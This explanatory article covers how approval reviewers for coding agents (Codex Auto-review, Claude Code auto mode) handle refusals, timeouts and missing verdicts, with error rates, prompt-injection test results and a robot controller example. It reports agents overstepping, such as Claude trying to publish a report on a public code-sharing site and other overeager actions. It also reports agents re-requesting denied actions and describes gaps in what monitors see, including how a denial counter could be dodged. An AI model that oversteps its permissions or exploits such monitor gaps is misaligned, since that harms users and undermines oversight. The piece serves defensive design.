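Refusing an action disrupts less work than holding a whole change. If the reviewer refuses the deletion, the agent can still edit files, run tests and look for a safer way to clear its data. It can also request the deletion again later, whereas the deletion itself may be permanent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The approval reviewer refused only that step and asked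 the user what to do next.

### Treating no verdict as a refusal

When the reviewer returns no verdict on an action, the harness must either run the action unchecked or refuse it. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100 is dangerous and each refusal costs $2 in extra work. Refusing all 100 costs $200, so refusal is the better rule if a dangerous action does more than $200 of damage on average. Losing the payments table would cost far more. The products described below let most routine actions through without review, so the requests that reach a reviewer are more likely than average to do serious harm.

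This argument holds only if a refusal causes little disruption. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If every false alarm ended the session, an agent that took 200 harmless actions would finish only 45% of the time (0.996²⁰⁰). Because the agent receives the refusal and continues working, a false alarm usually adds just one more attempt.

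People switch off approval checks that interrupt them too often, just as they do slow merge gates. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in a mode that skips permission checks. If a reviewer's failures stopped the agent, people would have another reason to work without a reviewer.

### How Codex Auto-review handles a request

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. It replaces the person who approves an agent's actions with a second Codex agent, which at launch ran GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting. OpenAI documents the steps:

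1. The implementing agent works in a sandbox, where most actions need no approval. A review starts when it asks to go further, for example by running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked network address, editing files outside the permitted folders or opening a new website.
2. Codex sends the reviewer the exact action and a shortened record of the session. The record includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can look up more information, though it rarely does.
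3. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives its reasons. Under the standard policy, a high-risk action needs enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies an action of critical risk.
4. Codex runs an approved action. If the reviewer denies it, Codex passes the reasons to the implementing agent.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent may continue only by a materially safer route; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. The user can approve one retry of the denied action. The reviewer also checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but can still refuse.

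The action also doesn't run after a timeout, but the agent gets the milder message mentioned earlier, that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is dangerous. The agent should drop the idea of deleting the payments table if the reviewer denied it, but asking again is reasonable if the reviewer timed out on a request to download a software package.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex also refuses an action if it cannot build the reviewer's prompt, if the review session fails or if it cannot read the reviewer's answer. The Codex app labels denied, aborted and timed-out reviews differently, so a developer can later tell whether the reviewer rejected the action or the review failed.

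### Seven denials in 10,000 actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three.

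The snapshot shows that refusals can cause little disruption, but it is weak evidence about safety because it doesn't include how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. The seven denials may not have prevented any harm either. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 such requests, so all seven denials could have been false alarms. However, some users may have approved actions that they should have refused, so some of Auto-review's denials in that sample may have been correct.

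To measure recall, Trębacz and colleagues used test sets of dangerous actions, many of them synthetic, because the company's real traffic contained too few:

- **Overeager actions, 90.3% denied.** The agent goes beyond what the user wanted. The cases included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.
- **Prompt injection, 99.3% denied.** Hostile instructions in something the agent reads lead it to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.
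- **The hard version of MonitoringBench, 96.1% caught.** This test looks at whole sessions, and a session counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any of its actions.

The last measure is more lenient than the others. If a session contained five harmful actions and the reviewer had an independent 50% chance of catching each, it would catch at least one in 97% of such sessions. The figures near 90% are a better guide for a single command that deletes the payments table. At that rate, about one such command in ten would get through.

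Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and they don't present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Auto-review reviews only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, and testers found cases where it could be misled into approving commands.

### When the agent keeps asking

Some agents respond to a refusal by requesting nearly the same action again. Codex therefore has a circuit breaker that ends the turn (the agent's work on one message from the user) after three denials in a row, or after ten denials among the last 50 reviews. It stops an agent that a working reviewer keeps refusing, whereas Cloudflare's circuit breaker, described earlier, stops calls to a failing reviewer.

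Any outcome other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent could avoid the limit of three if the reviewer kept denying two requests and then approving one. The other limit covers this case, since the tenth denial would come at the 14th review.

False alarms tend to cluster. If the reviewer mistakes one of the shop's own servers for an outside address, it may deny every request to that server. This makes three mistaken denials in a row more likely than they would be if false alarms were independent. If independent false alarms affected 0.9% of requests, the chance that any three given requests in a row would all be denied by mistake would be less than one in a million. Anthropic says repeated blocks in Claude Code usually mean its reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. When the breaker trips, the developer should therefore check the reviewer's settings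 as well as the agent's behaviour.

### What Claude Code does without a verdict

Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then lets the agent read files and edit files in its working folder. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to a reviewing model called the classifier.

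The classifier usually sees less than Codex's reviewer. When Claude Code sends the request itself, it includes the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls but leaves out the agent's explanations and the tools' results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and left out the results because they may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But without the results, if the agent asks to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

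In many sessions, Anthropic's server reviews the agent's actions in the same requests that run the agent. The table shows how Claude Code handled missing verdicts in late November 2026, according to Anthropic and its error reference.

| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The server does not review this session | Sends its own requests to the classifier |
| The server reviews the session but gives no verdict on an action | Refuses the action |
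| Ten responses in a row bring no verdict | Can end the turn, or the whole run if it is unattended |
| The classifier that Claude Code calls itself is unavailable | Does not run the action, and the agent can retry or do other work |
| Nobody answers a prompt about deleting a critical folder within two minutes | Refuses the deletion |
| The classifier cannot review a subagent's report | Delivers the report with a note to verify the work |

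The first two rows call for different responses. If a company's network strips out the request for a server review, no action in the session will get a verdict. Refusing them all would make auto mode useless, so it makes more sense to switch to another reviewer. If the server does review the session and one answer gets lost, refusing that action is enough. Claude Code tells the agent whether a retry might help, sometimes after waiting to delay the next attempt.

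The two-minute limit applies the same rule to human reviewers, since a developer who has gone to bed also returns no verdict. If no one answers in time, Claude Code refuses the deletion and tells the agent what to do instead, so the session can continue. After three unanswered prompts, it stops asking and refuses such deletions immediately.

A subagent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task. When the subagent finishes, the classifier checks its work and its report. Claude Code delivers the report even if this check doesn't happen. This is reasonable because reading a report does no irreversible harm, and the subagent's actions already went through the usual checks. If the main agent then asks to delete something because of the report, that request needs approval too. But a false statement in the report could still lead the main agent to write bad code, which auto mode would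 not catch because edits in the working folder need no approval.

A different limit applies when the classifier returns verdicts but keeps refusing. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, the agent skips the action and keeps working.

### Changes during 2026

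These rules changed quickly, partly in opposite directions. In the design that Anthropic first described, an unattended run ended after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, but by late November it continued after reaching those limits. Until version 2.1.280, Claude Code refused each action that got no verdict from the server but never ended the turn. Since then, it can stop after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

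Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it makes sense because an agent that has had three actions refused can often still do something else. If the reviewer has stopped responding, however, every action that needs approval will fail, and continuing may only waste money.

Two other changes separated reviewer faults from judgements about the action. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login could make every classifier request fail, so auto mode refused every action it checked until the login was renewed. Claude Code now renews the login and retries once. Before version 2.1.225, if a separate safety filter blocked the classifier's request, the agent got the same message as for a dangerous action, and the refusal counted towards the pause. The agent now gets a message that the action has not been judged unsafe, and the refusal no longer counts.

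All of these numbered versions came out after mid-July. A team that relies on any of this behaviour should test the version it runs, for example by cutting off the reviewer during a trial run.

### Anthropic's error rates

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which has instructions to block when in doubt, looks at every action that needs review. If it flags one, the model reasons about the same request and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the filter alone and then both stages together, using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

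| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through more than twice as many overeager actions. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, asking an agent to clean up a pull request does not permit it to overwrite the code's shared history.

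Later in 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers would also have added little to the classifier, according to the published counts. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having both check every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses and the classifier's had been independent, about 100 commands would have gotten past both, rather than the actual 110. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer who knows the shop's payment system would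 probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier using results from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked it with synthetic cases. Apollo then retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the separate set alone, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

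Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test both companies' products against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. We can infer little about the reviewers from this gap, because the underlying models differed so much. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, while switching from full access to Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

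### A reviewer outage at one in the morning

Suppose a developer at the shop leaves an agent working on the refund change overnight. The reviewer stops answering at 1 a.m. and recovers at 3 a.m., while the agent's own model keeps working. Neither product would run an unreviewed action during those two hours, but the agent might get much more done with one than with the other.

With Codex, the agent can still edit files and run tests inside the sandbox. If it asks to download a package, the review times out and the download does not happen. The agent can work on something else and ask again after 3 a.m., when the request should succeed without anyone's help. It might instead spend two hours asking repeatedly. The circuit breaker may not stop this, because it counts denials and OpenAI's documentation treats timeouts separately. Read literally, the documentation even implies that a timeout resets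 the count of consecutive denials.

With Claude Code, the agent can keep editing files in its working folder, but it needs a verdict for most shell commands, possibly including the one that runs the tests, unless the shop has written a rule to allow it. If the server normally reviews the session, ten responses in a row without a verdict can end an unattended run with an error. This could easily happen before 3 a.m., leaving the agent idle until morning. Anthropic documents this limit only for server reviews, so a session that calls the classifier itself might last through the outage.

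Codex's approach is better if the agent has plenty to do inside the sandbox. Stopping is better if all the remaining work depends on the refused action, because further attempts use up the quota and the developer can at least see from the error what happened. The shop can make the choice between them matter less by allowing its test command with a narrow rule, giving the agent several unrelated tasks, and using a script that restarts a stopped run after a delay, with reviews still on.

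An outage that affects only the reviewer may be fairly rare, since in both products the agent and the reviewer come from the same company. When Anthropic's server reviews the actions, the agent and the reviewer depend on the same requests. As with the shared outages discussed earlier, a reviewer that fails along with the agent adds little delay.

### When refusing everything is unsafe

Treating a missing verdict as a refusal is safe only if doing nothing is safe. It usually is for an agent that edits code, but it may not be for a machine that is already moving. If a robot arm is pressing against someone when its checker crashes, a controller that blocks every command will also block the command to move the arm away.

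*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a controller for robots whose plans come from a language model. A person signs a mission that lists the actions, objects and places the robot may use. For example, a hospital robot may carry one package of medicine from the pharmacy to Room 101. If the robot's camera picks up a sign that redirects deliveries to Room 103, the model may change its plan, but the controller refuses the new delivery because the signed mission lists Room 101. A separate check covers physical safety, and the robot acts only if both checks approve.

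If the mission check fails because of an error or out-of-date information, the controller refuses ordinary actions, so the robot can't continue its delivery. But a separate policy approves a few emergency actions in advance, each under narrow conditions, so the robot can still make itself safe. It can stop, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help.

In 240 attack trials, two language models proposed 109 actions outside the signed mission, and AuthGuard-R refused all of them. Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary. The trials tested whether the controller refuses unauthorised actions, not whether the emergency actions would keep a robot safe after the checker crashes.

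One early fault shows why the conditions on such actions matter. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission left out that condition, so the controller approved a return that nobody had intended. An emergency permission that is too broad creates the same problem at a time when the usual check is not working.

Refusing a command can also leave software in a dangerous state. Suppose the shop lets its agent switch on the refund feature for a live trial, and the feature starts paying customers twice just as the reviewer goes down. If the command to switch the feature off also needs approval, it will be refused and the double payments will continue. The shop could prepare a script that only switches the feature off, and write a rule that allows only that script. Claude Code applies such rules before it calls the classifier, so the script would still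 run during an outage.

It would be better for the agent to request a single script that switches the feature on, checks for duplicate payments and switches the feature off if any appear. The agent wouldn't need a second approval, because the reviewer would judge both the trial and how it would be stopped before any money moves.
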